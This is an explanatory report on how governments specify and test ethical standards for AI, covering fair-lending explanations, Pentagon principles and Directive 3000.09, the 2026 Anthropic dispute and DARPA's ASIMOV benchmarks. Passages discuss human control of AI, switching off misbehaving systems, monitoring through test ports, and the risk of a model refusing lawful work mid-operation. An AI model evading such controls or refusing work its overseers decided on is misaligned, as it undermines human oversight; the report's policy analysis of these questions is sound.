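# Ethical Standards for AI Systems: How Governments Specify and Test Them, and What Technical Explanation Can Contribute

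## What separates an ethical standard from a technical explanation?

An ethical standard for an artificial intelligence (AI) system states how the system ought to behave, so that people can judge its behaviour against it. A technical explanation describes what in the system, or in the data it received, produced a given output. Governments ask for both because they want systems to treat people fairly and obey the law, and they also want to know why a system did what it did. The same document often contains both demands, but they require different evidence, and an organisation can meet one while failing the other.

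Consider a lender that uses a machine-learning model to decide on loan applications. The model refuses an applicant, and the lender tells her that her postcode weighed more in the refusal than anything else. Assume that this explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the output. She still cannot tell whether the lender treated her properly, because three different questions are in play:

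- What standard applies to a lender that uses postcodes?
- Does the model's behaviour meet that standard across many applicants?
- Why did the model refuse this applicant?

The lender has answered only the last of these, and only in part.

Where people of one ethnicity live close together, a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. Górski (2026) warns in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that data which look neutral can carry race or gender into a credit score in this way. Lawyers call such an input a proxy, and whether a lender may use one depends on where it does business. In Britain, under Part 2 of the Equality Act 2010, a practice that applies to everybody alike is still indirect discrimination if it puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as race, at a particular disadvantage, unless the lender can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate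 aim. The lender need not have intended any harm.

American lenders now face a narrower rule. Until July 2026, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, referred to an "effects test", under which a neutral practice could count as discrimination because of its results. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule in force since 21 July. The official commentary now covers a neutral criterion only if it serves as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention" of favouring or disfavouring people by a protected characteristic, as quoted in Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*. A lender with no such intention could therefore have faced a Regulation B claim for using postcodes on 20 July but not on 21 July, even if its model, its refusals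 and its explanation of them stayed the same.

Two lawsuits could change the rule again. Two non-profit groups and two analytics companies sued in Washington in May. Two more organisations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Written arguments in the Washington case run until 12 January 2027, and lenders must follow the revised rule in the meantime (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*).

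Under the British standard, nobody can tell from one refusal whether the model puts an ethnic group at a disadvantage, because disadvantage is a comparison between groups. A common first measure is the adverse impact ratio, the approval rate for one group divided by the rate for a reference group. If the lender approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.75. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) points out that a low ratio may reflect real differences in creditworthiness. Default rates can mislead as well. A lender that estimated every risk perfectly, and approved everybody with less than a 10% chance of default, would still see different default rates in any two groups whose risks were spread differently below that line.

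Coots and colleagues compared profits instead, using 79,251 loans that an American online platform made in 2019. If a lender prices each loan correctly for its risk, loans to different groups should earn roughly the same return. But on this platform, loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to men earned 8.3% against 9.1% for women. Black borrowers and men therefore paid less than their risk warranted. The researchers traced the gaps in part to risk estimates that were too low for Black borrowers and too high for women. This is strong evidence about one platform, but it has two weaknesses. The data did not record race or gender, which had to be estimated from names, and the platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same inputs.

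The platform's model used neither race nor gender, so a faithful explanation of any single loan would have given both a weight of zero and would not have revealed the mispricing. Adding race and gender to the model would correct the estimates, but it would also break fair-lending law. Being equally accurate for every group and ignoring group membership are both recognisable ideas of fairness, and here a lender cannot do both. Whoever sets the standard has to choose between them, because a technical explanation can't determine which is the right one to require.

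An investigator can also study a model's behaviour without examining its internal workings. *An empirical analysis of pricing differences by demographic characteristics*, a study by researchers at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), used a statistical model of British mortgage rates to look for differences that remained after controlling for risk and type of mortgage. It found none by ethnicity, sex, sexual orientation or health condition, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes AI research note on price differences by demographic characteristics* (2025). A lender whose pricing nobody understands could pass such a check, so a system can be compliant even if it is opaque. However, the check covers only the prices that people paid for mortgages, so it would miss anyone whom every lender had turned away.

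Good results across many cases do not show that a system treated one person correctly. A clerical error can lead an otherwise fair system to refuse an applicant, and an explanation can help reveal the error. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, showed 8,860 British adults a series of invented credit decisions and asked them to accept or challenge each one. In one case, the algorithm had refused an applicant over a debt-collection account that she did not have. More than 90% of participants caught the mistake, and those who saw which features had mattered did slightly better than those who saw only a description of the available data.

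In the same experiment, a full and accurate explanation of a bad decision rule made people worse at noticing that it was bad. The algorithm refused an applicant who had an income of £180,000 and was using 11% of the available credit, because its rule used only past debt collections. Of the participants who saw only the description of the data, 77% challenged this refusal. The share was 18 percentage points lower among those who also saw the weight of each feature and the exact decision rule, yet they were somewhat more confident that they could challenge a bad decision. The refusal was wrong only by the researchers' own simplified prediction of missed payments, and real customers with money at stake might look harder.

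### Explanation and justification

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as a description, in terms a human can follow, of how a decision-maker went from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. The paper says a useful explanation answers at least one of these questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. If a lender tells a rejected applicant that her postcode weighed most, it answers only the first question. The lender might have refused her at any address if her income also fell short.

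*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) distinguishes explaining a decision, which means identifying the factors that led to it, from justifying it, which also means showing that the decision is the right and just one. A lender might justify using the postcode by arguing that borrowers in this district default more often than borrowers elsewhere with the same income and debts, that no less harmful input predicts default as well, and that the law permits a lender to act on that difference. The explanation alone cannot support any of these claims. The first two need data from many loans, and the third needs a standard.

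The British consumer charity Citizens Advice reported that people of colour spent on average £250 more than white people on car insurance, and argued that insurers had a responsibility to "explain and justify" unequal outcomes. An insurer could explain the difference by showing that its prices follow local accident claims, but it would still have to justify the unequal outcome.

Górski argues that people in the applicant's position mainly need justification, as the parties to a court case do. They expect the judge to set out the facts, the legal provisions and an argument that connects them, not to disclose which neurons fired. The comparison is a good one, but a judge's published reasons may differ from what actually led to the decision, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that people are notoriously inaccurate when they supply reasons after the event. A lender could likewise justify a refusal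 with a respectable argument about default rates when the model in fact based it on something else. Because a justification can be mere rationalisation in this way, there is reason to want a faithful explanation as well.

### The basic vocabulary of testing

Test and evaluation (T&E) is the process of finding out whether a system meets a standard by planning and gathering evidence about how it performs, and judging that evidence before and during use. Engineers divide this work in ways that matter for ethical standards.

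Verification checks whether a system conforms to its specification. If the specification requires the model to refuse anyone with two debt-collection accounts, a tester verifies it by confirming that it refuses those people and no others on that ground. Validation checks whether the system serves its intended purpose, in this case whether the people it refuses are poor risks. A program that correctly applies a bad rule passes verification but fails validation. Belton and colleagues suspect that seeing the exact rule may have led their participants to check that the algorithm had followed it and forget to ask whether the rule was sound. Another of their hypotheses is that more text makes errors harder to notice.

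Developmental testing checks a system against its specifications while engineers are still building it. The lender's data scientists might run the model on old applications whose outcomes they know and compare its error rate with the permitted maximum. Operational testing has real users work with the system in realistic conditions. Loan officers would use it on live applications, including incomplete ones and ones from a new housing estate whose postcode did not exist when the lender collected its training data. A model that did well on the old applications can still do badly on those from the new estate.

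A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. For example, it could consist of a thousand past loan applications, with a point for each correct prediction of repayment. The scores are easy to compare because every system is tested on the same cases, but they are harder to interpret. In this example, they would measure how accurately a system predicts repayment, not how fair it is, even if the benchmark were labeled a fairness test.

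This last problem is one of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring what Matters* that the idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed tests for things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality. Fairness can't be verified directly either. The adverse impact ratio has doubtful construct validity as a measure of discrimination because it also picks up differences in creditworthiness, as Coots and colleagues noted.

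BBQ is a benchmark for social bias in language models, the systems behind chatbots. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to choose. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ranked 53 models on a large collection of benchmarks. The ranking by BBQ accuracy resembled the rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. Those other bias tests often agree poorly with each other, so part of the reason may be that "bias" covers several different things. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a commercial model.

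### Why governments ask for both, and why the two run together

Governments have different reasons for setting standards of conduct and for asking for explanations. They set standards because the decisions matter. Górski notes, for example, that EU law treats credit scoring as high-risk because the scores determine access to money and to essential services such as housing and electricity. Governments ask for explanations because a person can hardly contest a refusal without knowing the reasons for it, and because supervisors need a way to trace faults. Some laws require explanations.

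Policy texts tend to combine these purposes. Górski reads recital 27 of the EU's AI Act as making explainability part of transparency, which is one of the ethical principles that make AI trustworthy. *Beyond XAI* (2023) cites a survey in which 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also address fairness. It is reasonable to want both, but a lender can't prove that it treats people fairly by offering a chart of feature weights.

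*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) observed that research on explainable AI rarely defines justification or relates it to explanation. Belton and colleagues themselves describe explainability as the provision of "clear reasons or justifications". Górski proposes reading the legal word "explanation" broadly enough to include justification. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also uses one word for both, but distinguishes factual explanations of which inputs influenced an outcome from normative explanations of why the relevant standard is just. A broad reading might well help the refused applicant in court, but separate words are safer for anyone testing the lender's model, because showing what caused a decision requires different evidence from showing that it was justified.

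The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up separate programmes for technical explanation and ethical standards. Its explainable AI programme was meant to help users understand, trust and manage AI systems, according to the software toolkit site XAITK. Its *ASIMOV* programme is meant to give developmental and operational testers benchmarks for the ethical behaviour of autonomous systems.

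## What ethical standards have armed forces set for their AI?

Testers need a written standard to judge the conduct of an autonomous system, and the US military has written several. The broadest are five ethical principles for AI, which the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, repeats them and requires AI in weapons to be consistent with them.

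### The five principles

| Principle | What it requires | Whom or what it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use | People |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Developers |
| Traceable | Relevant personnel understand the technology, its development and its operation, with the help of auditable methods, data sources and documentation | Developers, who have to explain |
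| Reliable | Each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses throughout its life | The machine and its testers |
| Governable | The AI does what its designers intended, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can be switched off if it misbehaves | The machine and its engineers |

Suppose engineers build a drone to find and attack armoured vehicles. The equitable principle requires them to look for unintended bias, such as mistaking farm lorries for armour more often in one region than in another. It does not limit how much bias may remain, so a team could take every reasonable step and still hand over a biased drone. The reliable and governable principles come closer to a standard for the machine itself, because a tester can fly the drone within its stated uses and check whether an operator can stop it.

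The traceable principle is the one that requires explanation, mainly of the technology and how developers built it. A unit could have complete records of the drone's training data and design and still not know why it dived at a bus. Directive 3000.09 goes slightly further. It requires weapons' technologies and data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that fits the possible consequences of a mistake. But it does not expressly require an explanation of each choice of target.

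Limits on whom the drone may attack come from the law of war, which among other things protects civilians, and from rules of engagement, the orders on when a force may fire. None of the five principles sets these limits.

The Pentagon has been slow to put the principles into routine practice. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for carrying them out, emphasizing oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a plan with 64 efforts, followed in 2022. According to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 29 of the 64 were still incomplete in April 2026. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts, and the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024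 and August 2025.

GAO also surveyed ten officials, each from a different AI project. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anybody would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to generalise from, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, officials have little reason to exaggerate their failure to follow guidance. The tenets are easy to neglect because, as GAO's Alissa Czyz pointed out, they come from a memo and not a formal department instruction.

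### Directive 3000.09

The directive has more formal weight than the tenets and is much more specific. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, signed the first version in 2012. Its core did not change when the department reissued it in January 2023, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The directive sets conditions for building and using autonomous weapons, but an official told Breaking Defense (2023) that it bans no particular weapon.

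Its definitions depend on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It is still autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. If an operator sends the drone against a particular column of three tanks, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon, even if it tracks the tanks and times the strike itself. If the operator sends it to attack any tank of a certain model that it finds in a valley, it is an autonomous weapon, because a type of tank does not count as a specific group.

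The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms or any system that is not a weapon. It could therefore exclude software that only proposes targets to a headquarters, even though such software may strongly influence whom the military attacks.

The directive's best-known requirement is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate". It can't mean that a person approves every shot, since an autonomous weapon by definition engages targets without further human intervention. Officials who review a weapon therefore have to look for human judgment in how the military plans to use it. For example, a commander might exercise that judgment before launch by choosing where and when the weapon may attack and what kind of vehicle it may target.

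There is a case for a word as flexible as "appropriate", because a ship's gun with seconds to stop an incoming missile cannot wait for human approval, while a drone that circles for an hour perhaps can. But the flexibility makes testing difficult, because two testers could agree on everything that happened in an exercise and still disagree about whether the level of judgment was appropriate.

The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area, and under other constraints, that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. This requirement is easier to test, because a tester can draw a boundary on a range and count how often the drone crosses it. Developers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but the directive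 does not define how many are acceptable.

An unintended engagement is, broadly, the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack, including excessive collateral damage. This standard mostly measures whether the weapon does what its users intend. If a commander deliberately sent the drone to attack an unlawful target and it did so, the engagement would not count as unintended. The directive addresses that danger by requiring the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

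### Review and testing before use

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. A weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings take it outside the earlier approval.

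Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this process. So are some defensive systems, such as the ship's gun, that fire only at objects and under an operator's supervision. In urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review.

A legal review assesses whether the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. The officials in the senior review need a preliminary legal review before development and a completed one before fielding. Unlike the policy standards, the law includes rules that the Pentagon did not write and cannot change by itself. The legal review also applies more widely than the senior review. It covers semi-autonomous weapons as well, and the directive requires it in a separate section that the deputy secretary's waiver does not cover. However, a weapon that passes can still be used unlawfully, so the duties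 on commanders and operators remain necessary.

The directive also requires developmental and operational testing under realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt. For the drone, this would mean testing against an opposing force that hides its tanks under farm netting, parks decoys in the open and jams the radio link. Testers have to look for unanticipated behaviour and test again when the software changes.

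These provisions are much more demanding about performance than about ethics. The senior officials verify before development that plans exist to make the weapon's AI consistent with the five principles, and before fielding that its use will be consistent with them. The directive specifies no test for either check. It assigns two offices to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles, a problem that DARPA later took up by trying to break the principles down into measures.

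### The January 2026 memo

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave "Responsible AI" a different meaning in a memo that orders the military to become an "AI-first" force. The memo is the new AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. Under a heading that sets "Utopian Idealism" against "Hard-Nosed Realism", it claims to clarify what responsible AI is. It rejects models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers and calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

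Three orders follow in the same passage. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer had 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity". The under secretary for acquisition had 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. The chief digital and AI officer must also ensure that all existing AI policy guidance aligns with the memo.

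Under the 2020 principles, responsibility meant that the people who build and use AI had a duty of care. In this passage, it mostly means that the department should buy models that answer truthfully and whose suppliers do not restrict lawful use. A model could meet both conditions and still be unreliable in combat.

The memo's public text does not abolish the requirement of human judgment. It mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgment, and it does not repeal the five principles. The memo also has a classified annex, so the public text may not be the whole policy.

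The memo gives officials ways to weaken the older standards. They could use the order to align existing guidance as grounds for revising the principles or the 2022 pathway. A new "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that do not come from statute, which could include the senior review of autonomous weapons, since that review comes from a department directive. Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who had to choose between meeting a deadline and ensuring an undefined level of human judgment would know that the secretary preferred meeting the deadline.

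Three months later, in April, the Pentagon approved a revision of the military's targeting doctrine. It did not publish the text, but Bloomberg obtained it, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries Bloomberg's report. The doctrine says that in current practice a human initiates actions. A new chapter on the future envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing only current practice.

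### The dispute with Anthropic

The demand for any lawful use soon led to a conflict with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first company to deploy a frontier model on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its limit on weapons was stricter than the government's standard, because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass review.

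Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives these dates in its account of the later court opinion. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and the department then ordered it removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days.

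Anthropic and the Pentagon both accepted that the military must obey the law, but they disagreed about whether a supplier may set further limits. Amodei held out because the products could be used for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing functions that the Pentagon considered necessary and within the contract.

A limit in a contract gives protection that a directive does not, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive whenever it likes but cannot change a contract without the supplier's consent. However, nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and a commander who relies on a model needs to know in advance what it will refuse to do. A refusal in the middle of an operation could endanger the people the limit was meant to protect.

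Court rulings have so far differed by statute. On 27 August 2026, a federal district court in California set aside one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The statute in that case applies only to sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the court held that it does not cover a company that enforces its usage restrictions in good faith.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, under a different statute, from 2018. That law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product's design or operation, and the majority held that training restrictions into Claude was such manipulation. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that its motives did not matter under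 the statute. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, though the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. The court did not decide whether the company's two limits were good ethical standards. But the decision makes it riskier for suppliers to build such limits into models they sell to the Pentagon. If suppliers respond by leaving such limits to the government, the government's own rules will matter more.

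### NSPM-11 and the overdue update

President Trump ordered a revision of those rules on 5 June 2026, while the lawsuits were under way. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security, and it rests on four pillars:

- Adoption means faster use of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers.
- Adaptation means making use of commercial and open-source systems from a range of suppliers.
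- Assurance means that systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, must operate in accordance with law and policy, and must go through testing. No company may be able to disable a system that the military depends on, or to change it materially without the government's approval.
- Accountability rules out censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and leaves commanders and heads of agencies responsible for compliance.

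The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's actions and their results, and to take corrective action. Controllability is close to the governable principle of 2020. Neither definition specifies which objectives a system should have. A drone could be fully steerable and controllable even if its commander gave it unlawful orders, so the ethical requirements have to come from the law, other policies and the prohibitions under accountability.

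Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told the department to review it every year afterwards. The new version must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command and operational authorities. The memorandum does not mention the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it does not order the department to keep or remove that requirement.

One week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the danger of revising the directive hastily. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for tightening the directive's definitions while keeping its basic approach.

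As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the update does not appear to have been published. The 2023 text is the latest public version, though the department could have changed its rules without publishing them. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is proceeding with its plans for autonomous weapons. A memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operating capability, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

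### What Congress has done

Congress could put the directive's requirements into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee included a framework for doing so in its draft of the annual defence bill for 2027. The draft would encourage the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, but also require it to ensure appropriate levels of human judgment (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

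The committee's text is more specific than the directive about what that judgment involves. Operators must receive adequate monitoring data and be able to supervise a system, intervene in or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. A tester can check for these features, which makes them a clear improvement on the word "appropriate". But a tired operator in charge of forty drones could have all of them and still exercise very little judgment.

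The bill would also require systems to keep records of the data and logic they use to select targets. This is closer to requiring an explanation of individual choices than the traceable principle is. The bill would create a repository of failures and near misses, and would forbid using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, which a separate bill proposed to ban.

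If the senior review were written into statute, the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could not waive it, because the board can waive only non-statutory requirements. Lawmakers have also drafted a provision that would require the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive and give the reason, the weapon involved and the expected duration, according to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory.

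The Senate committee's framework is not law. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), as of 17 November the House had passed its own defence bill, by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate had failed to open debate on the committee's version. Staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise. Both versions will expire unless Congress enacts a final bill before 3 January 2027. Work would then start again under Democratic leadership, with Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the Senate framework is largely based, in line to chair the Senate committee.

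## How did the Pentagon's research agency try to score ethical behaviour?

In January 2024, the Pentagon's research agency set out to make the five ethical principles testable. Its call for proposals, DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), asked companies and universities for benchmarks to quantify how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to behave ethically in it. The acronym honours Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer who published his Three Laws of Robotics in 1942. The robot-safety datasets in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) are also called ASIMOV but belong to a separate project.

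DARPA planned two phases of twelve months each. In the first, contractors would break the five principles down into things a tester can measure and try out their benchmarks in simulation. In the second, which DARPA could choose to skip, contractors would cut the benchmarks to a practical size and make the scenarios harder, and the government might collect real sensor data to compare with the simulated data.

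In December of that year, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts with CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales (UNSW). The contracts cover benchmarks for autonomous weapons, but not the weapons or the algorithms to run them. According to The New Republic, DARPA's budget request included $5 million for the programme in 2024 and $22 million in 2025. CoVar's contract was worth $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*.

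When DARPA announced the contracts, the programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." He thought the attempt could at least help the field agree on essential benchmarks.

The programme measures systems against what DARPA calls military operational values, the principles, standards or qualities that guide military personnel in operations. They consist of military doctrine, the law of war, the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and any other ethical standards that someone can list. DARPA also planned an advisory group on ethical, legal and societal implications to bring in views from outside the military. But the group only advises, so the standard remains largely the military's own. A high score would show only that a weapon follows the rules of engagement, which a critic might consider too permissive.

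### From a principle to a readiness level

The method starts with one of the five principles and divides it into key attributes, such as exercising care. Each attribute leads to values, actions and behaviours that a system or its developers should show. Each behaviour needs observables, which are facts a tester can extract from a simulation or the software itself. The results determine an Autonomy Readiness Level.

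DARPA's own examples show that it left much of this work to the contractors. Under "responsible", the example behaviour is that operators and systems exercised due care "appropriate for the given operational scenario", which is no easier to measure than the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment". Under "equitable" and "traceable", the examples describe what developers did, which evaluators cannot learn by watching a simulated drone. The example for "reliable" is the ability to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system, which belongs under the "governable" principle.

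The readiness levels are modelled on the Technology Readiness Levels, which engineers have used since the 1970s to rate how mature a technology is. A weapon might reach level 5 for "responsible" and level 8 for "equitable". DARPA asked contractors to define how many levels there should be and what each one means, but did not expect a complete scale by the end of the programme. The comparison with technical maturity is imperfect because a drone that behaves well over empty desert may behave badly over a town. DARPA therefore wanted to score each system against a particular situation, and it used three terms to keep the parts separate.

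A Reference is the set of requirements for a whole class of situations, here those involving autonomous weapons. An Instance is one scenario that testers measure against the Reference. An Approach is a particular piece of software or other solution that must handle the Instance. DARPA compares the Reference to the sections of the US wiring code that apply to a factory. The Instance is a specific safety problem in that factory, and the Approach is the procedure electricians follow to solve it.

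Suppose that a drone has to find a mobile radar and mark it for attack. The radar is on a truck beside a road, and some people are standing near it. The chain could then look like this:

| Step | In the search for the radar |
|---|---|
| Reference | Requirements for autonomous weapons |
| Instance | An air-to-ground search for a radar truck with people nearby |
| Approach | The software that flies the drone, recognises objects and decides whether to mark the truck |
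| Principle | Responsible |
| Key attribute | Exercise care |
| Behaviour | The drone does not mark a target when people are too close to it |
| Observable | Whether the drone marks the truck while anybody is within 50 metres of it |
| Readiness level | How difficult the scenario can become before the drone stops behaving this way |

The 50-metre figure makes the behaviour testable, because any two testers with the same simulation records would agree on whether the drone passed. However, the number does not follow from the word "responsible". Somebody has to choose it, and choosing 50 instead of 100 means deciding how much danger to bystanders is acceptable.

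Testers then make the scenario harder, for example by adding more people, weakening the radio link, changing the rules of engagement or having the enemy use deception. For the second phase, DARPA suggested including perfidy, such as pretending to surrender in order to attack, and orders that pose a dilemma under the law of war.

If the drone never marks the truck, it passes a test that checks only its output. But it may have recognised the people, estimated the harm and held back, or it may have mistaken the truck for a shed. To tell these cases apart, DARPA wanted "test ports", points where testers can read information inside the software as well as its final decision. In this scenario, one port could show which objects the drone had recognised and another its estimate of collateral damage. The ports would also help after a failure, since a drone that overlooks people needs a different repair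 from one that recognises them and marks the truck anyway.

Test ports require the software to be at least a "grey box", meaning that testers can see part of how it works, so a company that sells a sealed product could not have it scored properly. The ports also reveal only what the software has computed, and a drone may compute a damage estimate and then decide without using it.

DARPA hoped that testers could one day sort ethical decisions as they now sort technical ones, into true and false positives and negatives. A false positive could be a strike that a drone should not have made, and a false negative a strike that it should have made but didn't. This requires a correct answer for every scenario, which is easy to supply when the target is a truck alone in a desert, but much harder when a commander has to weigh a radar's importance against the danger to people beside it.

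### How DARPA would judge the benchmarks

DARPA also set three metrics for telling a good benchmark from a bad one. These metrics measure the quality of the Reference, not whether a weapon behaves well.

Coverage is the share of cases that the benchmark can handle. In DARPA's example, a benchmark that accurately measures 800 of 1,000 Instances has 80% coverage. The target was 80% in the first phase and 95% in the second. DARPA explains "accurately" as "correctly, or without outputting an error", but these are very different standards. A program that gave every weapon level 5 in every scenario would never output an error, so its coverage would be 100% on the looser reading.

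Repeatability has a similar problem, because DARPA's document defines it in two ways. In one passage, DARPA imagines 50 similar Instances with minor variations, such as a missing test port or radar data in place of infrared images. If 30 of them return the same scores, repeatability is 30/50, or 60%. The targets were 68% and then 95%. But the document's table of metrics defines repeatability as the number of times the benchmark returns the *correct* level, divided by the number of trials. A consistently wrong benchmark could therefore look highly repeatable under the first definition. If a drone deserves level 3 and the benchmark gives it level 7 in all 50 trials, repeatability is 100% under the first definition and 0% under the second.

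Only the stricter definition protects against this, and it depends on knowing the correct level. DARPA asks contractors to propose the ground truth, the answers a test is marked against, as part of their benchmark. A government team would evaluate the result and the advisory group would comment on it, but the solicitation does not explain how they would determine the correct level if they disagreed with a contractor or with each other.

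Compactness measures how far a contractor can shrink the benchmark. If the full version needs 100 inputs and the reduced version needs 40, compactness is 100/40, or 2.5. DARPA set no target for compactness and left it for discussion with contractors and testers. It also set a minimum for the reduced version's performance, but that minimum is unclear. The definition requires the reduced version to keep 90% of the coverage from the first phase, which would be only 72% coverage for a benchmark that had just met the 80% target. The worked example instead requires 90% coverage, and the separate coverage target for the second phase is 95%.

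A smaller benchmark is easier to run, so testers may be more willing to use it, but contractors might leave out something important. DARPA wanted them to compute how much each observable affects the result. An observable that records whether a soldier is surrendering would rarely affect the score if few simulated soldiers surrendered, so it might be among the first they cut.

### What the contractors have published

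*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest public account of such a benchmark. The paper does not name ASIMOV, but it uses the programme's terms, DARPA funded the research, and several of the researchers work for Kitware. They tested simple software that sends a simulated quadcopter to find and report military equipment, such as a mobile radar.

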